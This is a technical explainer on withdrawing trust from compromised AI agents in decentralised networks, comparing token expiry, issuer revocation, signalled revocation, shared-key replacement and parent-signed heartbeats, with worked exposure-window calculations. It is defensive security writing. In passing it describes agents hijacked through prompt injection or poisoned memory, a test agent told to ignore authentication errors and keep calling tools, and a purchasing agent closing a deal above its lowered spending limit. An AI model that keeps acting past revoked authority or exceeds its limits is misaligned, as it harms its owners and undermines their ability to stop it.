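# Revoking trust in a compromised agent: token expiry, peer-key deletion and session teardown in decentralised agent networks

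## How agents come to trust each other, and what revocation has to stop

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts and communicates without a person approving each step. Companies have begun to connect agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and the two may have different owners. Revocation withdraws trust from an agent that others had accepted. Once it is complete, they refuse everything that agent sends.

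Suppose agent A, run by a supplier of market data, sends prices to agent B, which buys raw materials for a manufacturer. An attacker gains control of A and starts sending false prices. They reach B over the usual connection with the usual proof of origin, and B keeps buying. B has to stop accepting A's messages, which requires a change on some machine in the network.

Agents other than B may also be affected. If B forwards A's prices to a third agent, C, then C relies on A without ever having checked it. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), a post on the software company's emerging technologies blog, describes the same problem for a client. The client proves its identity to an agent platform, and the platform then calls another tool, so the client depends on a tool with which it never established trust.

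### Keys, tokens and the program that checks them

B can recognise A in two main ways, by a key or by a token.

An agent's key pair consists of a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it hands out. Anyone who holds the public key can verify a signature made with the private one. The long-term pair by which other agents recognise an agent is its identity key, and the agents it communicates with directly are its peers. *WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) describes a simple way to use identity keys for encrypted connections between computers. Each machine keeps a list of the public keys it accepts, which administrators exchange beforehand, outside the protocol. Two machines then run a short handshake, one message each way, to produce temporary session keys. These keys encrypt the packets that follow, and the encrypted channel between the machines is called a tunnel. A machine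 drops any packet that it cannot match to a peer or that fails authentication.

The WireGuard documentation describes a timer that erases session keys when the two sides have not exchanged new ones for a while. The identity key has no such timer, so it stays on B's list until someone removes it.

A bearer token works more like a train ticket. It gives access to whoever presents it, usually until a stated time. The issuer is the service that grants the token and can withdraw it. The token's time to live, or TTL, is how long it stays valid after issue. The enforcement point is the program that accepts or refuses a request, which might be B itself, a gateway in front of B or a server that B uses. The issuer and enforcement point are often separate. In Red Hat's design, for example, the platform that coordinates the agents enforces the policy, while an external system holds it.

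A receiver can accept a signed token without contacting any other service, because the token itself carries the issuer's signature, the expiry time and the permissions to be checked. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token as a cached copy of an earlier permission, and that copy does not change when the issuer changes the permission. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) states that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks it entirely offline. Revocation is easier if receivers consult a service about each token, but every check then requires a network request, which slows transactions.

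With a trust list, the entry for A's key is on B's own machine, where B's operator can delete it without permission from an issuer. A token is harder to withdraw because A or a thief holds it, and nobody can recall the copies. But the trust-list entry has no expiry date, so B keeps trusting the key until someone deletes the entry. Deleting it at B also doesn't affect C, whereas an issuer's withdrawal can in principle reach every enforcement point that consults the issuer.

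Some networks use both keys and tokens. In the Agent Network Protocol, as *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes it, A first sends B a signed request. B fetches the document that lists A's public keys, verifies the signature and issues A a time-limited token, which A uses for later messages. If an operator deletes A's key but doesn't revoke the token, A can't get a new token but can keep using the existing one until it expires.

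### What "decentralised" means here

For the purposes of revocation, an agent network is decentralised when agents with different owners connect directly and no single operator controls every enforcement point. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance the agents share. In the lowest tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, several organisations accept a shared framework. In the last, the open environment, agents meet unknown counterparties and there is no central authority.

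An organisation that owns every machine in the network can order A's removal from all of them. The market-data supplier cannot do that because it does not own B, and the manufacturer cannot switch A off. Each can only act on its own systems and notify the other. Deliberate arrangements of this kind are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that firms rarely built systems of explicitly connected agents, even within a single organisation.

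Some decentralised agent networks still have a central registry. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed set of protocols for an "Internet of Agents", lets agents find each other directly but also has a global registry that signs an identity card for every agent. In *Pilot Protocol*, Teodor (2026) describes the agent network of the same name, which keeps a central registry of addresses and public keys, and calls full decentralisation "a future goal". A registry gives the network an obvious place to record that A is no longer trustworthy, but B's operator decides whether B reads and obeys that record.

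Some designs are less centralised than this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes agents that manage their own keys and assert their identity to each other directly. It also covers tokens that an agent can restrict further and pass on without contacting the issuer. The paper calls revocation of these tokens "largely unsolved" because, if a user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate mechanism for passing the revocation down the chain.

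### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an agent's compromise to the last harmful action that anyone accepts from it. It has six parts. The times in the table, in seconds, are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Part | What happens | When it ends | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A sends false prices and nobody has realised | A person or a monitoring program suspects A | 1,200 |
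| Deciding | Someone with the authority weighs the evidence | That person orders the revocation | 300 |
| Recording | The issuer, registry or peer writes the revocation down | The record is in permanent storage | 1 |
| Delivering | The news travels towards the enforcement points | It has reached the systems responsible for them | 4 |
| Enforcing | Each enforcement point changes what it accepts | All of them refuse A's next message | 10 |
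| Draining | Work that B accepted earlier runs on | The last such job finishes or stops | 45 |

The number of harmful actions is then a matter of multiplication:

accepted harmful actions = actions per second × seconds of exposure

The parts add up to 1,560 seconds. If A sends two false prices a second, and B works through its backlog at the same rate at the end, B acts on 3,120 false prices. Instant delivery would reduce that number by eight, while noticing A in half the time would reduce it by 1,200. With other numbers the ranking could reverse, so it helps to keep the parts separate before comparing the speed of revocation methods.

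The methods also skip different parts of revocation. When B's operator deletes A's key from B's own list, the same machine records and enforces the revocation, so no notice has to be delivered to B. Expiry needs neither recording nor delivery, as long as nobody renews the credential.

The last four parts follow *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which defines six checkpoints for a revocation: the issuer records it, the sender queues a message, the network acknowledges delivery, a receiver stores the message, every gateway installs the refusal, and finally no forbidden effect occurs during a stated period. Noticing and deciding come before the first checkpoint, so the scheme does not measure them.

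Delivering a revocation should be treated separately from enforcing it, because a receiver can acknowledge a revocation that its gateways completely fail to enforce. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by placing eight gateways behind two receivers, revoking a session, and using a firewall rule to block the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared successful to the sender. Its gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of 225 calls took effect in each of 30 repetitions. That proportion reflects the experiment's design, which assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways, and does not estimate how often this happens in the field.

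Draining is the easiest part to forget. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that before a token is revoked, it may already have created another token, started a long-running job, or authorised the first half of a transaction whose second half runs without checking the token again. Revoking the original token does not stop any of these.

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, applies the same formula with the TTL as the time. He argues that speed deserves as much attention as duration, since a person making one request a second makes 60 in a minute, while a program making 10,000 a second makes 600,000. He also simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The agent completed 500 unauthorised operations when revocation took 5 ticks to reach it, and 6,000 when its credential stayed valid for 60 ticks.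 Both totals match the formula exactly because the simulated agent acts at a constant rate, so they confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence about a real incident. He also counts damage only from the moment the authority revokes, which would leave out 1,500 of the 1,560 seconds in the example above.

The formula also doesn't measure harm. One bad order for a year's supply of copper can cost more than a thousand small ones, and Parakhin concedes that a capable attacker would choose the most damaging operations first. He adds that revoking an agent's credential does not take back information it has already read, such as fifty customer records.

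### Stolen, turned or faulty

False prices from A look much the same to B whatever the cause. The right response depends on the cause all the same.

A thief may have copied A's token while A still works properly. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking agent on public Wi-Fi, whose intercepted token lets someone alter flights or insert payments days after the original session ended. The issuer only has to invalidate the stolen token and give A a new one, and A can keep working. A stolen identity key is worse, because every peer has to replace A's old public key with a new one, and any peer that has not done so will still mistake the thief for A.

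Malicious input can change what A does with its keys without exposing them. A might read a web page that contains hidden instructions (prompt injection), or an attacker might plant false entries in the memory that A keeps between tasks. A's signatures remain genuine, so B's checks still pass, and replacing A's credentials doesn't help because the new ones go to the same compromised agent. Responders have to cut off A itself until someone has cleaned its instructions and memory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists memory poisoning, detected injections and leaked credentials among the triggers for revocation. It proposes four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that operators don't confuse revoking an agent with deleting it and lose the audit records. South warns that a compromised agent that has only been revoked may keep its registration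 and trust relationships, which could be used later, and therefore recommends permanent removal as the final step. An operator can follow both recommendations by removing A's access everywhere and keeping the audit records.

A faulty agent has no attacker behind it. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Cutting it off from every supplier would be disproportionate, because rechecking the limit before committing would have prevented the error. Some faults do call for cutting the agent off completely, such as a bug that makes A flood B with wrong prices. But A's owner then has every reason to help, and B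 can expect to restore the connection once the owner has fixed A.

B's operator will often not know at first which of these has happened, so it makes sense to start with a response that is quick and easy to reverse, and to leave permanent measures until someone has examined A.

### Four positions

Engineers disagree about which mechanism to rely on most. Some would give A only short-lived credentials and refuse to renew them when something goes wrong. Others would have the issuer revoke A's credential before it expires or limit it from the start, for example to a fixed number of operations. A third group would have each peer delete A's key from its own list and close the tunnel. A fourth would combine these, using short lifetimes to cover any enforcement point that the issuer's message or a peer's deletion fails to reach.

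## Waiting for tokens to expire or redeploying credentials

An operator who relies on expiry gives A a credential that lasts for minutes or hours, and A fetches a new one before the old one runs out. To cut A off, the operator tells the issuer to stop renewing the credential. B refuses A's requests once the expiry time passes on B's own clock. B doesn't need to be notified, so this works even if an attacker has blocked every notice to B.

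The idea comes from digital certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular name or has permission to do something. Issuers traditionally published lists of the certificates they had withdrawn. Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, argued that most systems could do without these lists. An ordinary certificate was good until its expiry date unless the receiver heard otherwise, so a careful receiver always had to check. Rivest preferred a simpler guarantee: "This certificate is good until the expiration date. Period." A receiver who wants more recent evidence asks the sender for a newer certificate. The sender fetches it, so a receiver that is a busy server doesn't have to.

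Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, built a version for websites. Each certificate lasted four days, and a program on the web server fetched a new one before it ran out. To revoke a site, the issuer stopped supplying new certificates. They argued for this design partly because revocation checks worked so badly. A browser that could not reach the issuer's status service usually accepted the certificate anyway, so an attacker could defeat revocation by blocking the check. Browser makers allowed this because a traveller at an airport may have to open a login page before the network lets any other traffic through. A browser can warn about an expired certificate without making any network request.

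They chose four days because browsers stored status answers for about that long, so a revocation could take days to have an effect anyway. Markham (2014), in *Short-lived certs*, similarly argued on a Mozilla mailing list that a three-day certificate without revocation is about as risky as a one-year certificate whose thief has saved a "good" answer from the status service that is valid for three days. Two years earlier, in an email that Langley (2012) quotes and answers in *Short Lived Certificates*, Kirk Hall of Trend Micro had objected that if a key leaked soon after issue, a quick revocation would reach the vast majority of users, because no attacker would be feeding them saved answers. Markham's comparison concerns the remaining users, who are the victims of a capable attacker. Practice has since moved towards short lifetimes. As of 2026, web certificates that last up to seven days can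 leave out revocation information, according to Ristić in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates*.

Agents need much shorter credential lifetimes than websites. An agent that takes 10 actions a second could take about 3.5 million in four days. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, therefore recommends using tokens that last less than an hour instead of a revocation service. The recommended lifetime for temporary sub-agents' tokens is typically a few minutes.

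Expiry can also end an attack that nobody has noticed, which no form of revocation can do. Suppose a thief copies a five-minute token from A's log files and has no way to request another. The token is useless within five minutes, whereas A's owner in the earlier example took twenty minutes to become suspicious. Similar reasoning applies to keys. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) describes frequent rotation as a way to compensate for keeping keys in software, where an attacker can copy them. All three authors work for WinMagic, which proposes keys an attacker cannot extract.

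This only works, though, if each renewal replaces the key. Topalovic and colleagues' prototype reused the same public key in every new certificate. A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so a thief with the private key could collect each new certificate and keep impersonating the site until the owner noticed.

### What B checks

B can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. Suppose A receives such a token at 10:00 and it expires at 11:00. An attacker gains control of A at 10:15. A's owner becomes suspicious at 10:35 and orders the revocation at 10:40, after which the issuer no longer renews the token.

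At 10:45 A sends B a false price. B verifies the issuer's signature, which is still correct because nobody has altered the token. B then checks its clock, finds that the token has fifteen minutes left, confirms that it permits price messages, and accepts the price. All three checks worked as designed, but the issuer's decision at 10:40 changed only the issuer's own records, which B's checks do not use.

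B therefore keeps accepting A's prices until 11:00, twenty minutes after the decision. In the earlier example, recording, delivering and enforcing a revocation took fifteen seconds. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for computing across organisations, has no faster method yet and leaves immediate revocation to future work.

### The remaining window

Call the TTL T, and let u be the token's age when the issuer stops renewing. From then on the token works for

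remaining window = T − u

The window is longest, at T, when the token is brand new. If the decision is equally likely to come at any moment in the token's life, u and the window both average T/2.

That average assumes that A waits until its token expires before requesting another. Real software renews early in case a request fails. SPIRE, an open-source program that issues identities to other software, by default renews certificates halfway through their lives, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. A's current certificate is then never older than T/2, so the remaining window lies between T/2 and T and averages 3T/4. An attacker can extend the window further by making A request a fresh credential every few seconds, so that the latest credential always has nearly T left. Planning for T is therefore safer than planning for T/2.

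The table applies this to an agent that takes 10 harmful actions a second. The last two columns give the rate of renewal requests from a network of 1,000 agents, which is 1,000/T a second if they renew at expiry and twice that if they renew halfway through each token's lifetime.

| TTL | Most actions after cut-off | Average, renewing at expiry | Average, renewing halfway | Renewals per second, at expiry | Renewals per second, halfway |
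|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 150 | 225 | 33 | 67 |

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for signed tokens. Some products allow much longer lifetimes. The vendor SPIRL lets customers set a token lifetime from one hour to seven days, and a seven-day token would allow about six million actions.

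Receivers often tolerate some difference between clocks, and a tolerance of c seconds extends the longest window to T + c. An example configuration in Avassa's vendor documentation, *SPIFFE Authentication*, allows one minute, which adds 600 actions to every figure in the three action columns. The difference is small for a one-hour token, but the longest window for a 30-second token triples to 90 seconds. An operator who shortens the TTL without reducing the tolerance will get much less protection than the table shows. A slow clock at B has the same effect as extra tolerance, while a fast one makes B reject honest agents' tokens before they expire.

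The renewal load looks manageable for 1,000 agents with 30-second credentials, which would need about 67 signing requests a second. SPIFFE's documentation gives SPIRE's default limit as 500 a second from one IP address for each type of credential. But 10,000 agents behind one address would need 667 a second, and even 1,000 would exceed the limit if they all restarted within the same second.

B doesn't have to accept the issuer's choice of T. Rivest argued that the receiver should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the receiver bears the risk of a wrong decision. His example was an electronic badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room, which might require proof of employment no more than a day old, whatever the company's usual schedule. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for verifying who may approve a transaction, applies this by giving each piece of evidence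 a maximum age that depends partly on the risk. B could accept an hour-old token for a routine price but require one issued in the last thirty seconds before ordering a year's supply of copper. The token must therefore carry its issue time as well as its expiry time. Setting its own age limit also gives B some control even though the supplier runs the issuer, which matters in a network with several owners.

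Delegated tokens need a limit too, or A could pass on a permission that lasts longer than A's own. *AIP* requires receivers to reject any delegated token that expires later than the token it came from, so any token A has delegated to sub-agents expires no later than A's own.

### Long-running agents and automatic renewal

All these windows start when the issuer stops renewing A's token. Until then, a compromised A can keep renewing it like any other agent, so the exposure has no limit. Over eight hours with a 30-second TTL, A could renew at least 960 times and take 288,000 harmful actions. The total exposure is the time until the issuer refuses renewal plus at most T + c, and shortening T reduces only the second part.

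This weakens the usual answer to the objection that short-lived tokens disrupt long tasks. An agent that negotiates for several days would need hundreds of five-minute tokens, and if one expired between placing an order and confirming payment, the purchase could be left half done. South notes that long-running tasks may outlast their first access tokens and need a secure way to refresh them. The usual answer is that renewal can be automatic. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes a setup in which an administrator generates a single join token for a new machine, and SPIRE then issues the machine an identity and rotates it. Honest agents can run this way for months without anyone renewing their credentials by hand.

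That answers the practical complaint convincingly, but it also means that a compromised agent can run for months unless something at the issuer distinguishes it from an honest one. SPIRE identifies a program by properties such as its user account, its container image or the group of containers it belongs to. An attacker who has planted instructions in A's memory changes none of these, so A still qualifies for renewal. Short lifetimes remove the need to notify B, but someone still has to detect the problem and tell the issuer.

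Rivest treated key compromise as a separate problem. He proposed that the owner of a compromised key publish a "suicide note", a message signed with that key declaring it no longer valid. A network of bureaus would collect these notes and issue "certificates of health", each stating that the bureau had received no evidence against a key. A receiver could demand a recent certificate. So even his scheme for abolishing revocation lists included a service that collects reports of compromised keys and stops certifying those keys.

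Some vendors recommend expiry as a backstop. Ratify's *Revocation*, a documentation page for a system of agent credentials, suggests issuing certificates that last one hour, renewing them on a regular heartbeat, and revoking them only when something goes wrong. The page says that a compromised certificate would then work for at most one hour, even if revocation fails entirely. That is right if the revocation doesn't reach receivers, but if the issuer is never told to stop renewing, the hour starts again with each renewal.

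### When the issuer is down

The remaining credential lifetime that lets a revoked agent keep working also lets honest agents keep working when the issuer fails, until their credentials expire and B refuses them. If agents renew halfway through the lifetime T, the first lose access T/2 after the failure and the last by T. With one-hour credentials, the operator has at least thirty minutes to repair the issuer before any agent loses access. That falls to two and a half minutes with five-minute credentials and fifteen seconds with 30-second credentials, which is too short for any human response.

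SPIRE lets an operator set this trade-off by specifying how long an outage certificates should survive, with a minimum of 24 hours. According to SPIFFE, SPIRE then renews each certificate when that much time remains before it expires. SPIRE also requires at least 12 hours between issue and renewal, so a certificate must last at least 36 hours. This gives the operator at least a day to fix a broken issuer, but it also lets an attacker keep using a certificate for at least a day after the issuer refuses to renew it.

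After repeated failures to reach the server, SPIRE's local program can wait up to four minutes by default before trying again. Agents whose certificates have already expired may therefore stay cut off for a few minutes after the server returns, although an operator can shorten the wait.

Attackers can exploit this dependence by flooding the issuer with traffic so that tokens cannot be renewed. Topalovic and colleagues considered this attack against websites renewing certificates and pointed out that it would have to last for days. Against agents with five-minute tokens, it would need to last only minutes. Running several issuers helps. If B accepted expired tokens during an outage, anyone holding a revoked token could keep using it by knocking the issuer offline. If B always rejects expired tokens, an attack on the issuer can stop honest agents from working but cannot prolong a revoked agent's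 access.

### Heartbeats from a parent agent

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) tries to keep the window short without a separate renewal for every agent. His design is for parent agents that create sub-agents, and it mainly addresses the case where an operator shuts down the parent but the sub-agents keep working with credentials they already hold.

In this design a sub-agent's credential can last for 24 hours but works only with a recent heartbeat, a short message that the parent signs every ten seconds to identify the current ten-second period. When a sub-agent contacts B, B sends it a random number, and the sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat. B then checks that the heartbeat is at most three periods old, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to a child of that parent, and that the sub-agent's signature is correct.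 To do this, B needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it stored beforehand.

If the parent stops, B accepts its last heartbeat for the rest of the period in which it was sent and for three more periods, which is at most 40 seconds plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. He reports a 90-fold improvement over a one-hour token, but the improvement over a five-minute token is only 7.5-fold, and a 30-second token has a shorter window than the heartbeat design.

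The more convincing advantage is that a parent signs one heartbeat per period however many sub-agents it has, whereas an issuer has to sign each renewal separately. Sending the 168-byte heartbeat to 1,000 sub-agents every ten seconds uses about 16 kilobytes a second.

Deochake also tested the design on agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. Five were making tool calls when he killed their parent. With heartbeats, 48 more calls succeeded over 11.9 seconds and none after that. With one-hour tokens, 175 succeeded in 44.7 seconds, and at the same rate the full hour would allow about 14,000. In another test, he instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. It tried ten more calls, and all failed. The paper's claim of zero calls after revocation refers to this second test and counts only calls made after the window had closed.

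One result exceeded the stated 8-second limit. The lowest agent in a three-level hierarchy lost access after 8.16 seconds, but Deochake lists the test as passed. The overshoot is small, but the design promises a guaranteed limit. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiments ran on one workstation rather than on a network spread across several sites. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a later proposal, describes the design as having a bounded window, but only under its assumptions about timing and keys.

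Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and B will accept them until someone sends B a message to stop trusting that key. Deochake acknowledges this and makes the demanding assumption that the key sits in protected hardware from which an attacker cannot extract it.

Cutting off one sub-agent while its siblings continue also looks harder than he suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but all the siblings receive the same heartbeat and include the heartbeat's signature in every request. The excluded sub-agent could get a fresh heartbeat from a cooperating sibling, or copy it from unencrypted traffic, and still pass B's checks. Binding each heartbeat to one sub-agent would prevent this, but the parent would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for each.

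Honest sub-agents stop working after 40 seconds without a heartbeat. Occasional lost messages have little effect. In a simulation where the network dropped 10% of heartbeats, receivers refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. The result was much worse when agents passed heartbeats to one another, as they might in a decentralised network. When 100 simulated agents each forwarded heartbeats to three others, the heartbeats never reached about 11% of them. Forwarding to five others solved the problem in that simulation, where connections stayed fixed and no agents joined or left. A parent can also issue heartbeats in advance to cover an expected disconnection, but a sub-agent can keep using these after the parent stops issuing them, so the window grows by roughly the time they cover.

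Heartbeats would let the market-data supplier cut A off from B without contacting B. The supplier would stop the parent, and B would refuse A within a minute. The manufacturer could not do this. If the supplier has not noticed the attack, or does not want to stop the parent, the heartbeats continue and B has to cut A off by some other means.

### Replacing a shared key

Waiting does not work for a credential that has no expiry time. A common example is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. Suppose 50 purchasing agents share one key to a supplier's ordering service and an attacker gains control of one of them. If the service refuses the key, it also locks out the other 49 agents, so the operator has to replace the key everywhere.

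The operator first creates a second key, and the service temporarily accepts both. The operator then sends the new key to each agent, which may have to restart to load it, and deletes the old key once every agent has switched. If a restart takes a minute and the operator restarts ten agents at a time, the changeover lasts five minutes. The attacker can use the old key throughout, enough time for 3,000 more actions at 10 a second. Deleting the old key first would cut the attacker off almost immediately, but all the honest agents would fail until they loaded the new one, and the last ten would wait five minutes.

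It is also hard to tell when the changeover has finished. An operator would normally watch the service's logs until nobody uses the old key. But the attacker is still using it, and with a shared key the attacker's requests look like those of an honest agent that has not yet switched. The operator eventually has to delete the old key anyway, and any agent that was offline during the changeover, or that keeps the old key in memory, then stops working.

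Topalovic and colleagues used a program to make web servers load new certificates. It pointed the server to the new certificate file and then triggered a restart that left existing connections open. This avoids interrupting honest users, but a connection that an attacker has already opened may also survive.

The new key must not reach the compromised agent. If all 50 agents read their keys from the same store and the operator forgets to remove the compromised agent's access to it, that agent will download the new key with the rest, and the changeover will not have locked it out.

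Giving each agent its own key avoids most of this. The service deletes one key, the other 49 agents continue, and the operator can see from the logs which agent made each request. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system that works this way. When an operator deletes a parent agent, the system also finds all the agents below it and revokes their keys. The operator has to issue and store 50 keys instead of one, but software can handle this easily. Individual keys help less when the operator knows that a key has leaked but cannot tell which agent it came from. The operator then needs to replace all 50, either one at a time or all together.

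## Having the issuer withdraw or limit a credential

In the example above, the issuer stopped renewing A's token at 10:40, but B kept accepting A's prices until 11:00. To close that gap, B can check with the issuer that each token is still valid, or the issuer can notify B when it revokes one. The issuer can also limit the damage by granting a credential that stops working after a fixed number of operations.

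### Asking the issuer about each token

Many agents get their tokens through OAuth, a framework that lets a person or company give a program limited access to a service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines how a receiver asks the issuer about an OAuth token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet technical standards, issued it as a Proposed Standard.

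Suppose the issuer revoked A's token at 10:40 and A sends B a false price at 10:45. B forwards the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection. B also sends its own credentials, because otherwise an attacker could submit guessed tokens until one was valid. The issuer checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, whether its signature is correct and whether A may use it at B. Because the token has been revoked, the issuer replies with a short record whose "active" field is false rather than true. B therefore refuses the price, even though the token would not have expired until 11:00.

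A negative reply gives no reason. Richer recommends this so that the issuer doesn't disclose its internal state, but B then can't tell a revoked token from an expired one. B refuses the new price but doesn't learn that it should also review the prices it has accepted since the attack at 10:15.

The main drawback is that every check requires a network request. If 1,000 agents each take 10 actions a second, their receivers send the issuer 10,000 queries a second, compared with about 67 renewals a second for 30-second credentials. Receivers can reduce this load by storing each answer. If they store answers for five seconds and each agent deals with one receiver, the load falls to 200 queries a second, but a revoked agent may get five more seconds, or 50 more actions. Richer forbids storing an answer beyond the token's expiry time but otherwise lets the designer choose the period, or turn storage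 off for sensitive systems.

A stored answer works much like a five-second token that B fetches for itself. B chooses how long the answer lasts, as Rivest thought the receiver should, and A isn't involved in renewing it. But the issuer learns when and how often B deals with each agent, which a manufacturer might not want a supplier or a shared registry to know.

### Telling the issuer to revoke

B's query returns the right answer only if someone has told the issuer about A. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also a Proposed Standard, defines a request for revoking a token. The program that holds the token sends it to the issuer with the program's own login credentials. The issuer confirms that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates the token.

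The standard designed the request for a user who logs out or uninstalls an application, and states that it is not generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens. In the example, A holds the token, and an attacker who controls A has no reason to request its revocation. A's owner can send the request if it has copies of both the token and A's login credentials, but B cannot. The issuer can still revoke tokens on its own in response to a threat, but the standard does not define how B would ask it to.

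A responder also needs the issuer to revoke both of A's OAuth tokens: the access token, which A shows to B, and the refresh token, which A uses to get new access tokens. If the issuer revokes only the refresh token at 10:40, A's access token still works until 11:00, just as if the issuer had refused a renewal. If it revokes only the access token, A can immediately use the refresh token to get another. The standard requires issuers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens.

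*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that lets another party, such as a company's security monitoring tool, ask the issuer to revoke everything a named user holds. The issuer must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before granting new ones. Revoking access tokens is optional, because an issuer may be unable to withdraw a token that receivers check for themselves.

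A success reply means only that the issuer has started the revocation. The monitoring tool could receive one at 10:40 and report the incident as contained while A's access token worked for another twenty minutes. Parecki added an optional message to the caller confirming that revocation is complete. The request also identifies a person, so it can't single out one of that person's agents. If an employee has five agents working overnight and one misbehaves, all five become unable to renew their access and can't resume until the employee logs in. Anyone who steals the monitoring tool's credential can log out every user it covers, so Parecki recommends signed requests that are valid for about five minutes.

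Parecki, an engineer at Okta, wrote this draft, and the IETF never adopted it. The latest version expired in August 2026, and the draft has no formal standing.

For tokens that receivers check offline, Parecki points to a published list of token statuses. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies such a list, and the IETF has queued it for publication as a Proposed Standard. B can consult its copy of the list without asking about each token, but the copy is only as recent as B's last download. The list resembles the revocation lists that Rivest wanted to eliminate, which also require the receiver to keep fetching new copies.

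### Credentials that one revocation misses

An order to revoke may cover only some of the credentials an attacker can use. Buildkite runs a service that builds and tests software, and its *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes how a customer's administrator can revoke the organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens during a suspected incident without contacting support. The revocation includes connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many AI agents use to reach outside tools.

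Buildkite says the control does not affect personal API tokens, agent tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens, or any authorisation that a user grants after the administrator confirms. (Buildkite's "agents" are programs that run build jobs and need not involve AI.) An attacker who has taken over an employee's browser session could therefore lose an OAuth connection and then use the session to authorise a new one, so the administrator also has to end the session through another control.

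Partial revocation is often deliberate. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announces that administrators can delete all of a user's personal access tokens without touching the user's SSH keys, which are another way to log in. This lets legitimate work continue when the administrator knows which kind of credential leaked. Otherwise, the safe course is to go through every kind of credential the agent might hold, which requires a list made before the incident.

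### Sending the revocation to B

The issuer can also contact receivers itself. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to do this, and its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines messages about session changes. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) explains that the framework lets a sender and a receiver agree on which types of event to exchange. It then delivers the events asynchronously, so the sender doesn't wait for the receiver to act. Tulshibagwale co-wrote CAEP and is chief technology officer of SGNL, an identity company.

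In the example, the supplier's issuer and B would set up this connection before any incident. At 10:40 the issuer revokes A's token and sends B a "session revoked" event. B receives it a few seconds later and adds A's session to a local list. When A sends a price at 10:45, B checks the token as usual, finds the session on the list and refuses the message. B can remove the entry after 11:00, when the token will have expired.

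This arrangement adds no overhead to requests from honest agents, because B never has to contact the issuer about them. But B must respond to the event by refusing access. CAEP defines the message, and each receiver's own software must find and close the affected sessions, a step that failed in Liu and colleagues' gateway experiment.

When no event arrives, B also can't tell whether none was sent or the connection is blocked. If an attacker blocks the event, B keeps accepting A's prices. A regular "nothing to report" message fixes this, provided that B treats a missing one as a warning and starts asking the issuer about each token.

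OpenID Foundation members approved both specifications on 2 September 2025, according to the Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The specifications are final, so the Foundation will not revise them further. A profile meant to make different companies' CAEP products work together is still unfinished. The Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that reviewers' comments required changes, and that the working group agreed on 15 September 2026 to make them and then restart the review. The two review periods take 75 days, so the profile is unlikely to become final before December 2026.

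This matters more in a decentralised network than inside one company. If 100 companies each run an issuer and want to receive revocations from all the others, they need 9,900 one-way connections, and each connection requires the two companies to have compatible software.

### When B cannot reach the issuer

Richer specifies that the issuer should report a token as inactive when it can't determine the token's status. He gives no rule for a receiver that gets no reply, so B's operator has to choose one.

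B fails closed if it refuses any request it cannot check. Suppose B buys from 40 suppliers whose agents all use the same issuer, and the issuer's database is down from 09:00 to 09:30. B rejects prices from all 40 and can't place orders, although nobody has attacked any of them. If the factory needs copper that morning, the production line may stop.

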